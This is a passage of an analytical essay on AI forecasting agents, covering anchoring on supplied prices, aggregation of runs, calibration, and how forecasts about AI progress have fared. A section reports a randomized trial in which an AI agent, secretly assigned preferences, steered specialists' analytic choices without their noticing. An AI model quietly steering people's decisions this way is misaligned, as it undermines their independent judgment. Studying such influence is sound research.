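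*One Shot Is Not Enough*, written by the developer of a bot in the Metaculus tournament, raises a similar concern. One of the bot's agents does the research and summarizes the articles, but its output can still run to 25,000 words. Sending all of it to ten forecasting runs would be too expensive, so another model condenses it into a brief. All ten runs read the same brief, and none sees another run's forecast.

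When the developer replaced a single batch of searches with several rounds of research, disagreement among the ten runs halved. The share of questions on which a supervisor had to step in because forecasts diverged too far fell from 21% to 6%. The developer suspects that the brief is pushing the runs towards one conclusion, and is trying to make it more neutral or have it highlight conflicting evidence.

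Better evidence should also produce more agreement, so the drop isn't necessarily a fault. The bot's median tournament score rose by more than 70% after the change, but the questions were different. A fairer test would give some runs the shared brief and let others research the same questions independently, then compare the two groups' average forecasts.

### Independent runs and a supervisor

Alur and colleagues have ten agents research each question separately. They say single runs are unstable partly because an agent may rely too heavily on a wrong base rate or miss a key fact. A supervisor model then reads the agents' reasoning, identifies where they disagree, and searches for facts that could settle the disagreement, such as the correct base rate. It gives a new forecast and rates its confidence in the change as high, medium or low. The system uses the new forecast only if confidence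 is high, and otherwise keeps the average of the ten agents' forecasts.

They compared this with simpler ways of combining the runs on ForecastBench:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| A single run | 0.1182–0.1199 |
| A model picks the best of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| A model merges the forecasts without searching | 0.1168 |
| Mean | 0.1140 |
| Median | 0.1138 |
| Supervisor that searches | 0.1125 |

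Most of the improvement came from averaging. The supervisor added only 0.0015, and a model that merged the forecasts without running new searches did worse than their mean. Alur and colleagues found that such models gave too much weight to outlying opinions. In Murphy's preliminary tests, a version of the AIA supervisor also did worse than the mean, so the supervisor's benefit may not carry over to other agents.

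A supervisor can correct a run that searched in the wrong direction or misread its evidence, if other runs did better. But it can't detect an error that all the runs share. If ten agents see the same misleading price and move their forecasts towards it, the supervisor will find no disagreement to investigate.

Operators could detect shared anchoring by giving the supplied estimate to only half of the runs. The gap between the two halves' average forecasts would measure how far the estimate had moved the forecast. This gap would be noisy on a single question. Market forecasts from Murphy's plain agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro had a standard deviation of about 9 points between runs, so with five runs in each half, a gap of up to about 12 points could be chance. The average gap over a few hundred questions would be much more precise.

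At the typical $0.15 to $0.50 per run, ten runs also cost $1.50 to $5 per question, not counting the supervisor. Fewer runs may be enough, since Alur and colleagues found that scores on busy markets improved sharply from one run to five but only modestly from five to 15. In Metaculus's spring results, teams that combined two to ten different bots performed about equally well, and larger teams did worse.

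An operator could also rely more on the supplied estimate when runs disagree. Murphy tested a formula that moves the runs' average towards the market price, and moves it further the more the runs differ. When Murphy tuned the formula on ForecastBench questions, the best setting was no adjustment, possibly because the runs had already seen the price.

### A written running estimate

Murphy's Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster fills in a short form each time it acts. The form contains its running probability estimate, its confidence level, the evidence for and against, and the questions still open. The agent also has to explain why its estimate changed.

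This design mainly addresses how the agent uses evidence, because it keeps both sides of the case in view. The open questions also feed into the next searches, so the form could help the agent choose better searches, but Murphy had no good way to test that.

Adding the form raised the Brier Index on market questions by 5.3 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro (95% interval 3.3 to 7.7) and by 4.1 with Gemini 3 Flash, but made no clear difference with GPT-5.4. It had little effect on questions about data series with any of the three models. Murphy doesn't know why it didn't help GPT-5.4.

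With the form, the standard deviation between runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 9.4 points to 3.0, and the score was about 84.2, compared with 81.5 for copying the market price. Every run had that price, so the runs may have agreed more because they anchored on it more. But if they had only moved towards the price, the score should have been near 81.5.

Some of the benefit of such a form can come from having an estimate to use when the model fails to submit a forecast. In earlier tests with Kimi K2.5, the gains were large, but without the form the model submitted a forecast on only 6% of market questions, and the program counted the rest as 50%. With the form, the program could use the last written estimate instead. Murphy left these results out of the main comparison for that reason.

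One published trace suggests that an agent that writes down a probability after every step won't necessarily anchor on its first entry. The agent was asked whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. After one search, it wrote down 5%, because attempts to rename places usually fail. It then learned of the presidential order and a change on Google Maps, and raised its forecast to 65% in one step, which it would not have done if it had been strongly anchored to 5%.

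A test of the agent's memory also suggests that the written estimate isn't a harmful anchor. Murphy compared the normal agent, which keeps all its earlier search results, with one that keeps only the latest form and the latest search result. If the estimate were a harmful anchor, removing the older evidence should have made the forecasts worse, because the agent would have less evidence to correct it. The agent with less memory scored 2.4 points higher, though the interval ran from −0.2 to 4.4. The form also summarizes the evidence, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the estimate.

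Murphy also tried having a program calculate the updates instead of the model. After each search, a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the event were going to happen, and separately if it were not. The program added 0.5 to each rating, then multiplied the odds by the ratio of the first rating to the second. For example, if the forecast is 30% and the ratings are 6 and 3, the ratio is 6.5/3.5, or 1.86, which raises the forecast to 44%.

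The formula did worse than letting the model write its own estimates. On the same search results for 80 questions, the best version of the formula scored 65.7 on the Brier Index, compared with 70.4 for the model's own estimates and 63.1 for the starting estimate, which used no research. That version weakened each update to 35% of its calculated strength, because successive searches often return the same evidence, which the formula would otherwise count repeatedly. With that correction, the 30% in the example rises only to 35%. A formula lets the operator control how far each result moves the forecast, but its accuracy is limited by the quality of the ratings it uses.

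The form adds little cost because the agent fills it in during calls it makes anyway. Murphy puts the cost of a full evaluation with Gemini 3.1 Pro at about $250 for 400 questions with five runs each, or 12.5 cents per run. Without discounts for text repeated between steps, the evaluation would cost about $1,000. Each question takes one to eight minutes.

### Rules about how much to search

If supplied estimates make agents stop early, operators could require a minimum number of searches. Existing agents usually have a maximum instead. A minimum addresses only the amount of research, and an agent can meet it by rewording the same query.

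A minimum of eight tool calls would also spend money on near-certain questions, where research helps little. Murphy's agent makes about 5.5 tool calls per Polymarket question, so the minimum would raise the average by at least 2.5 calls. *TimeSeek* instead proposes a policy that decides for each question whether to forecast directly, search first, or defer to the market. Such a policy could also depend on where the supplied estimate came from.

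Requiring an agent to work through a list of unanswered questions may be better than requiring a set number of searches. The bot in *One Shot Is Not Enough* first numbers the most important uncertainties and ties each planned search to one of them. It stops when it has addressed them all or run out of steps. The developer first tried a plan that also covered base rates, background conditions and contrarian views, but the model did each part worse as it had more to do at once.

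The case that prompted this redesign shows how an agent can anchor on a number it worked out itself. The question was whether the US Supreme Court would agree to hear at least ten new cases between 24 February and 1 May 2026. The old bot, which had only one batch of searches, found that the court takes 65 to 75 cases per term. It divided this by about 40 active weeks to estimate 15 to 18 cases in the period, and answered 76.4%. But the court takes cases unevenly over the year, as the official records for earlier terms would have shown. The developer thinks a good forecaster would have said 10% to 15%. With two weeks left in the period, the court had taken three cases.

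That bot needed to check whether the yearly average applied to those particular weeks, and more searches for the average would not have helped it do so. It had no way to open the documents that might have contained the answer.

Requirements can also direct what an agent searches for. *Hindcast* starts with queries about both the outcome and the factors likely to drive it. A query about those factors might have led the agent forecasting the Brazilian bill to the climate summit. An instruction to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis helped four of the six models tested with a wrong guess, and it adds only a line of text and a few extra searches.

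### Prompts that aim at the crowd

Developers can also build the crowd's opinion into an agent without showing it a price. In an earlier project at Metaculus, Wilson wrote a program that searches for better forecasting prompts. It improved the forecasts of GPT-4.1-nano significantly and those of GPT-4.1 moderately, but not those of DeepSeek-R1. The best prompts for GPT-4.1 also worked well on another OpenAI model, o4-mini, but not on Claude Sonnet 4.

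These gains depended on how the program scored forecasts. Wilson treated the Metaculus community's forecast as the "perfect predictor", the one with the highest possible expected score, so a prompt scored better whenever it brought the model closer to the crowd, and even a justified disagreement counted as an error.

Metaculus later used the optimised GPT-4.1 prompt in its live autumn 2025 tournament, where outcomes determined the scores. Over about 350 questions, the optimised prompt averaged +2.76 points per question, compared with +4.71 for the original. Metaculus has suggested several explanations for the lower score, such as out-of-date community forecasts and an unrepresentative set of questions, but hasn't tested them. In its survey of bot developers that season, prize winners who judged their bots by the community's forecast tended to score lower than other winners, though the correlation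 was not statistically significant (*r* = −0.32, p = 0.08).

A crowd forecast can therefore be useful as an input, which the agent weighs against whatever else it finds. It can still be a poor training target, because the agent learns to answer like the crowd even on questions where it has better information.

Prompts with "Bayesian" in their descriptive titles scored significantly worse than others in both rounds of the Metaculus experiments, although there were only a few such prompts. Murphy's formula also did poorly. Together, these results suggest that telling a model to follow Bayes' rule doesn't make it weigh evidence well.

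Giving the same model several personas, such as an optimist and a skeptic, also helped little. One prize winner called the personas a mistake, and Metaculus found little or no improvement in an informal trial and a 30-question experiment. Giving every persona the same material can vary the interpretation, but it doesn't supply missing evidence.

### Correcting the final number

The design that needs the least extra compute leaves the agent unchanged and adjusts its forecasts afterwards. Platt scaling corrects a model's tendency to give forecasts too close to 50% by multiplying the log odds of each forecast by a constant, and sometimes adding a second constant. Alur and colleagues multiplied by √3 (about 1.73), a value from earlier research, which raises a 60% forecast to 67% and an 85% forecast to 95%.

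This improved their ForecastBench score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, about four times the supervisor's gain, at almost no cost. Fitting the constants on a different set of questions gave 0.1104. Murphy found no clear gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the benefit depends on how much a model already hedges.

Platt scaling can't remove an anchor that differs from question to question, because it gives identical forecasts the same correction. Suppose an agent moves halfway towards a user's guess that deserves no weight. On one question, its research supports 30% and the guess is 70%. On another, its research supports 70% and the guess is 30%. The agent answers 50% both times. Over many such pairs, half of the events happen, so the forecasts look calibrated and Platt scaling doesn't change them. But each forecast is 20 points from what the research supports, which adds 0.04 to its expected Brier score.

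Scaling can even make anchoring worse. If research justifies 45% and a guess of 75% pulls the agent to 60%, scaling the log odds by √3 raises the forecast further, to 67%. A well-calibrated market price needs no such correction, so an operator who combines an agent with a market should scale the agent's forecast before mixing in the price. This is impossible if the agent has already moved its forecast towards the price, because scaling would also distort the part that came from the market.

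Murphy tested a version with a separate adjustment for each source of questions, because the agent tended to be overconfident on Polymarket and underconfident on the economic database DBnomics. This could help if an agent relied too heavily on one platform's prices in general, but it can't separate misleading prices from good ones on the same platform.

Correcting a forecast for anchoring requires the supplied estimate as well as the forecast. If an agent always moves halfway towards estimates that deserve no weight, doubling its forecast and subtracting the estimate gives the probability its research justified. In the two examples, the forecast is 50% both times, but the corrected probabilities are 2 × 50% − 70% = 30% and 2 × 50% − 30% = 70%.

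An operator would fit a statistical model that predicts outcomes from the agent's forecast and the supplied estimate. A negative weight on the estimate would mean the agent relied on it too much, and a positive weight would mean too little. Fitting the model requires a saved copy of every supplied estimate and probably hundreds of resolved questions, grouped by the estimate's source because a market price and a user's guess need different weights. The correction only adjusts how much the estimate counted in the answer and can't recover evidence the agent never looked for.

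## How far can AI forecasts about AI progress be trusted?

An operator deciding how much to trust a forecast needs a track record on similar questions that have already resolved. For questions about AI progress, that record is short and consists mostly of human forecasts. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI "a forecasting anomaly" because the top human and AI forecasters do well on other subjects but have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. He would like automated forecasts to inform AI policy and grantmaking, where many people already take forecasts seriously.

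### How people have done

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and a reader who took their "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

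Todd also checked his own forecasts. In August 2025 he joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a Forecasting Research Institute project that collects forecasts from more than 330 specialists and 60 superforecasters. He predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, would reach 32% by the end of 2026. Most of the panel predicted lower scores, but the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. His forecast of 23% for LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, was also above average, and AI reached 53% a year early.

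Forecasts about the wider economy were more mixed. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion may turn out to be too high.

A survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, gives a better impression of human forecasters. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would be at the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research group, published the results:

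| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software issues) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
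| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Where the table gives two starting values, the second includes OpenAI's o3 model, whose results came out while the survey was running. The median forecast was close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. It was far too low on revenue and too high on public concern.

The survey's respondents expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 and were almost exactly right. Todd's forecast, made more than half a year after theirs, was 32% for a date one year later. The two surveys may have counted scores differently, but people evidently could forecast this benchmark well with what they knew in early 2025. The respondents were an unusual group, since the AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than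 people by 2030. The forecasts of that half scored about the same as those of respondents who expected it later.

### A 5% forecast and a proof

Alexander's main example is about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven math problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. He reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year.

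OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September. On 20 November, the day after Alexander's article appeared, Levent Alpöge released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge works at Anthropic and found the proof with its model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean community blog certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled it and several independent programs had checked it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors.

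When an event given a 5% chance happens, that alone is weak evidence of bad forecasting. A calibrated forecaster who gives 5% to each of 20 unrelated events has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of seeing at least one happen. Alexander also chose this forecast as an example of underestimation, so its failure is unsurprising.

The miss is still evidence against the forecast, but how far it should lower a reader's trust depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose a reader thought there was an 80% chance that 5% was the right probability and a 20% chance that 50% was. The proof was ten times as likely in the second case, so the reader should now give that case 0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05), or 71%. A reader who began at 5% for the second case should now be at 34%. Both figures are too high if the reader only heard about the forecast because it failed.

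A long list of forecasts would be far more informative. If forecasters gave a 5% chance to each of 40 unrelated AI milestones and eight of them happened, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation, because accurate forecasts would produce eight or more less than one time in a thousand. But AI milestones are rarely unrelated. The misses on FrontierMath and on the Millennium problems may both come from one mistake about how fast AI was improving at mathematics, so they are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than two independent errors would be. The human and AI forecasts of 5% aren't independent either if the AI systems had read people's predictions.

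In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains how he answered LEAP's question about whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem. A solution counts only if the Clay institute accepts it, and the institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Because of these requirements, Mayland gave a probability of 2% for 2027 and felt he had "pretty much ruled this out".

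Under the Clay rule, a proof released in November 2026 can't count before late 2028, so Mayland's 2% will look excellent. If Todd was answering the same question, his 7% for the end of 2027, which he calls "woefully off", was too high. Judging from the number itself, the 5% for 2026 probably came from a question with a looser rule, because under the Clay rule a forecaster would have had no reason to go above zero.

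### AI forecasters on AI questions

Apart from the 5%, all the evidence so far has been about people. AI systems now match top human forecasters on general questions, but they could be better or worse than those forecasters on questions about AI. The more direct evidence is scattered, and some of it suggests that AI systems *over*estimate progress.

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.4, with unrestricted web search, was asked whether any system would pass 90% on a coding benchmark by June 2025. It found that the best scores had reached about 85% by early 2025, extrapolated from how quickly models were improving, and wrongly answered Yes. The date had already passed, so the model could have looked for the result instead.

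*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on 568 resolved Metaculus questions, without search tools. On the 24 technology questions in one of its comparisons, the models' probabilities were on average 25 percentage points too high. The sample is tiny and "technology" covers much more than AI, but if language models generally underrated technological change, the probabilities would have been too low.

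Language models know a fair amount about existing AI systems. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026), an entry in a competition to predict how AI systems will perform on unseen benchmarks, found that the models ranked 77% to 80% of pairs of systems correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They did worse with newer systems, which may be partly because they don't know about recent releases. But a simple statistical method that used only features of the systems' names lost about as much accuracy, so newer systems seem harder to rank by any method.

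Another difficulty is that many policy questions are conditional, meaning they ask what would happen if a government passed a law or a company paused its training. Alexander reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters.

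### Old base rates

Anchoring could explain the underestimates if forecasters start from how slowly things used to happen and adjust too little. Mathematicians had solved one Millennium problem, the Poincaré conjecture, in the 25 years since the Clay institute announced the prizes. The obvious starting point is therefore a 4% chance per year, which suggests 1 − 0.96⁵ = 18% over five years. In late 2025, the median forecasts for 2030 were 20.4% among LEAP's experts and 20.5% among its superforecasters. For the second half of 2026, the same base rate gives about 2%, and a forecaster who added a little for recent progress in AI could easily have ended at 5%.

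The resemblance could be a coincidence, since nobody has shown that the forecasters reasoned this way. Panelists who knew the two-year rule would also have realized that only proofs from roughly the next three years could count. A 20% chance over three years is about 7% per year, well above the base rate.

Mayland, for one, considered the base rate but didn't stay near it. He thought one solution in 25 years was too generous a rate, because the problems were already about 100 years old on average when the prizes were created. He gave more weight to a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half away from solving one. Mayland's forecast for 2030 was 40%, twice the median.

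Todd's account of his own mistakes sounds more like anchoring, though it could also describe reasonable uncertainty. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the earlier trend, and his forecasts were often halfway between the two. If the old trend leads to a score of 20%, the new one leads to 60%, and both are equally likely, a forecast of 40% has the lowest expected squared error, even though it will be 20 points off either way. The outcome alone doesn't show whether a forecaster chose the midpoint for this reason or adjusted too little from the old trend. Todd says he had corrected the mistake by the end of 2025, which fits uncertainty better than anchoring.

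For AI agents, the best examples of excessive trust in the past have nothing to do with AI. FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* describes three failures by agents running on Claude Opus 4.6:

- The EU had amended its sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme every two to three months in 2025. The agent gave 95%, in two separate runs, to another amendment between 15 October and the end of the year. None came.
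- The Argentine peso had lost 6.5% in five days. The agent gave 85% to a fall of at least 8% by the end of the year, although an election six days later was likely to strengthen the currency. The peso rallied after the vote and ended about 5% down.
- No election for mayor of New York had drawn 1.3 million voters since 2001, so the agent gave 25% to the 2025 election doing so. An unusually competitive race drew 2.2 million.

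In the Iranian case, more searching would not have helped, because the agent's mistake was in how it used what it had found. The agent had noted that the September package was comprehensive, that an October deadline had driven it, and that it might reduce the need for further action. It then dismissed the possibility of a pause because a pause "contradicts established patterns". FutureSearch picked these cases while reviewing bad forecasts, so they don't show how common the problem is, though the company says it has seen this error more often than the reverse.

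Trusting historical patterns doesn't by itself make an agent underestimate AI. An agent will expect little from AI if it starts from the history of the Millennium problems, and a lot if it starts from the history of AI benchmarks. GPT-5.4 started from benchmark history when it forecast the coding benchmark, and it was too optimistic. If agents do consistently underestimate AI, their choice of history must be part of the cause.

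### Out-of-date figures and published timelines

The AI Digest survey contains the best-documented case of a misleading starting number. It gave $4.7 billion as the three companies' annualized revenue, but the OpenAI part of that figure was from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the year-end total at about $6.4 billion and suggests that respondents may have anchored on the old number.

The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the figure in the survey. If respondents had multiplied $6.4 billion by 3.4 instead, they would have forecast about $21.8 billion, closing 40% of the gap between the median forecast and the true $30.4 billion. Epoch AI's own estimate is lower, at 22%. It uses a forecast of $19.2 billion, which is triple $6.4 billion, because many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple. By either estimate, most of the error came from the growth rate, since revenue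 actually grew to about 4.8 times $6.4 billion. Respondents weren't irrational to multiply the survey's figure, because they had every reason to trust it and couldn't have known it deserved less weight without looking it up.

An out-of-date figure did less harm on SWE-Bench Verified. Some respondents reasoned from the 55% that the survey first displayed, because the organisers didn't update it until several weeks after the release. Starting from that figure should have made forecasts too low, but the median forecast was too high. Respondents' forecasts were also far from the other starting values, such as the 24.5% on OSWorld.

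The final rankings are weak evidence that newer information helped forecasters. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, one staff member came 41st out of 413 overall and eighth among the 138 people who had answered before o3. So only eight of the top 41 had answered before o3, compared with the roughly 14 we would expect if timing made no difference. Later respondents knew more in general, so we can't attribute the difference to the reference figures alone.

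An agent that searches will also find timelines that other people have published. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median answer of December 2035 for a Millennium problem, based on only 17 contributors. The question requires an AI that works independently and a peer-reviewed publication, so a proof found jointly by a mathematician and Claude might not count. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of this kind. An agent that read either date as a current estimate of when the mathematics would be done would be badly misled. Checking whether any agent did so requires its search trace, because the 5% forecast alone doesn't show it.

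### How the question is put

Timelines for AI also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2016, Katja Grace, who runs the AI Impacts surveys, asked leading AI scientists when machines would reach various milestones, and 352 replied, according to Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*. In these surveys, asking when machines will be able to do every *task* better than people produces dates decades earlier than asking about every *job*. Jobs consist of tasks, so the answers should be close together. As with the percentages and odds for human extinction, many respondents apparently had no settled number in mind before they were asked.

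Wording was also a problem in LEAP, where the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers objected to how it had presented a question about future scenarios. The question asked panelists to predict a later judgment by other people, not the probability of the scenario. For example, a panelist who is certain that progress will be ambiguous might expect 30% of judges to call it rapid without believing there is a 30% chance of rapid progress.

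An agent that picks up such a figure can repeat the error without anchoring, by misreading what the number measures. But wording can't explain every wrong forecast. The panel's FrontierMath forecast was far too low, even though a FrontierMath score is the same however the question describes it.

### Explanations that don't need anchoring

Some forecasters lacked information or used the wrong method. Mayland was surprised that the panel's median was so low and suspected that many members had never seen the remark by Hassabis. On Cybench, respondents thought companies would hesitate to report high scores that might suggest dangerous hacking abilities. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated that when benchmark scores grow steadily on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects the same number of points each year will forecast too low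 at first, even with current data.

Progress also sped up, so many forecasters who weighed the earlier evidence correctly would still have predicted too little. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very fast, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, though, events have moved only 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

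Forecasters who were merely surprised by acceleration should make smaller errors once the new pace is widely known, whereas forecasters anchored on the old pace should remain too low for several rounds. Todd's forecasts improved within a year, which fits surprise better. Alexander's claim that forecasters have been too low *every* year fits anchoring better, but it also fits progress that keeps accelerating. Distinguishing the two would require forecasts made just after the pace was measured.

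The record also depends on which forecasts people remember. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, tracks the "loudest public predictions" about AI. By September it had settled five and judged four wrong, all because AI had progressed more slowly than predicted. The wrong forecasts included claims that AI would replace radiologists and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Someone who read only this site would conclude that people overestimate AI.

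The site and Todd disagree less than it seems, because the site counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd counts it as a small error. Both also depend on which predictions somebody chose to include, and with enough public predictions to choose from, somebody will have been right about almost anything. For example, Todd points out that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the breakthrough in mathematics, which a critic then called "pure fantasy".

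Some individuals seem to have forecast AI well. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews the essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, whose technical predictions mostly held up. The essay correctly predicted that chatbots would develop into agents and that by 2023 AI would earn enough to pay for $100 million training runs. Its political and cultural predictions mostly failed. Nardo credits the technical successes to extrapolating straight lines on logarithmic graphs, and warns that this method doesn't carry over to politics, which increasingly determines how AI develops. An AI agent's good results on benchmark questions would therefore be a poor reason to trust its forecast of a law or an international agreement.

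The out-of-date revenue figure is the only possible anchor with a measurable link to an error, and it accounts for less than half of that error. The evidence for anchoring on old base rates consists of numbers that happen to be close together and Todd's recollection of how he reasoned. Both cases concern people, and the anchoring explanation is plausible but untested for AI agents.

### Shared errors

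A wrong forecast does more damage if people who consult different AI systems all get the same one. Spiro measured how similar three models' errors were, where an error is the model's probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, which he takes to mean that the three work as "a single oracle with noise".

The correlation of 0.77 exaggerates how much the models have in common. Each error is the difference between a forecast and the outcome, so two models' errors on the same question are correlated even if their forecasts are unrelated. Suppose two forecasters produce independent random probabilities with a standard deviation of 20 points, and half of the events happen. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecast a variance of 0.04, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86, which makes 0.77 unremarkable.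 Comparing how far each model departs from a good crowd forecast would be a better test of shared mistakes.

The direction of the errors is more convincing. All three models overestimated probabilities, by 7 to 14 points on average. On technology questions, their bias nearly matched that of human forecasters before the launch of ChatGPT (25 points for both). Spiro suggests that the models learned human biases from their training data. However, the comparison covers only five subjects and includes just 16 technology questions from the earlier period.

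He also looked for signs that AI errors had spread to people. He took 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and compared the crowd's forecasts from shortly before the launch with those from at least three months after it. The crowd had moved towards the models' forecasts, but not significantly more than its movement towards the truth would explain (p = 0.36). The test was weak because it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed, ended soon after the launch, and used forecasts from later models than the one people could have consulted.

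### What people do with an agent's opinion

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin), published by Anthropic in October 2026, tested deference directly in a randomized trial. Fifty specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, spent about an hour analysing data with an AI agent. They had to estimate how an advisory programme affected members of a fictional farming cooperative, then recommend whether to expand or end the programme.

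Along the way, the participants made four decisions with two defensible options each, such as which measure of productivity to use. Without their knowledge, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favor, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. That rate would result if they followed the agent in 72% of decisions and ignored it in the rest, splitting evenly between the two options.

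The agent also had a randomly assigned preference about the final recommendation. This moved people's choices by 17 points, but the effect wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.069). The earlier decisions may have mattered more. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

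When the participants later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. A colleague reading those justifications would have seen little sign that the choices came from an AI.

The trial wasn't about forecasting, and following the agent wasn't a mistake, because both options were defensible. The agent also argued for its choice, which may persuade people more than a probability alone would. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report, the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The late registration is unlikely to explain an effect this large, but the secondary results warrant more caution.

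Deferring to an AI can also make people more accurate. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park et al., 2024), a study of 991 people, found that AI assistants improved their forecasts. A blanket rule to ignore or follow AI forecasts would therefore be too crude, because the benefit depends on how accurate the AI is on the questions at hand. Its accuracy on general questions is weak evidence of its accuracy on AI progress.

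If many people consult the same agent, averaging their forecasts won't remove its mistakes. Suppose the agent's forecast is 20 points too low and each of 50 advisers gives it 70% of the weight. If their own estimates are right on average, their average forecast will still be 14 points too low. And if they publish their forecasts without mentioning the agent, the next agent to search the web could find 50 apparently independent human forecasts that agree with it. Nobody has documented such a feedback loop in forecasts about AI, but the trial suggests how one could start.

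### What to ask of such a forecast

Someone who receives a forecast about AI progress should first ask for every number the agent was given, with its date and source. This includes the background figures in the question and any market price or earlier forecast. In the AI Digest survey, a date next to the OpenAI figure would have shown respondents that it was out of date. The reader should also ask for the exact resolution rule, because a good forecast about mathematics can be a bad one if the question resolves on what the Clay institute does.

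Readers can use the search trace to check which published timelines the agent found, which history it used as its base rate, and whether it looked for reasons that history might no longer apply. If the notes contain such a reason, as they did in the Iranian sanctions case, the final answer should address it.

The most direct check is to rerun the agent with different starting numbers. One set of runs could begin with a published median of 2030 and another with 2045. If the agent's own medians are 2031 and 2037, the anchoring index is 6 / 15 = 0.4, which would be far too high if the operator had made up the starting dates and labeled them as arbitrary. Other reruns could base the forecast on benchmark scores instead of the rate at which Millennium problems have been solved, or ask about jobs instead of tasks.

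Each version needs several runs. If forecasts vary as much between runs as those of Murphy's plain agent, a gap of more than 8 points between two ten-run averages would be unlikely to arise by chance. At typical prices, the 20 runs would cost between $3 and $10.

A forecast that barely changes in these tests can still be wrong, because every run may rely on the same outdated assumptions about what AI can do. If the forecast moves from 5% to 30% when the base rate changes, the user should focus on which base rate is appropriate and ask the agent to justify its choice.
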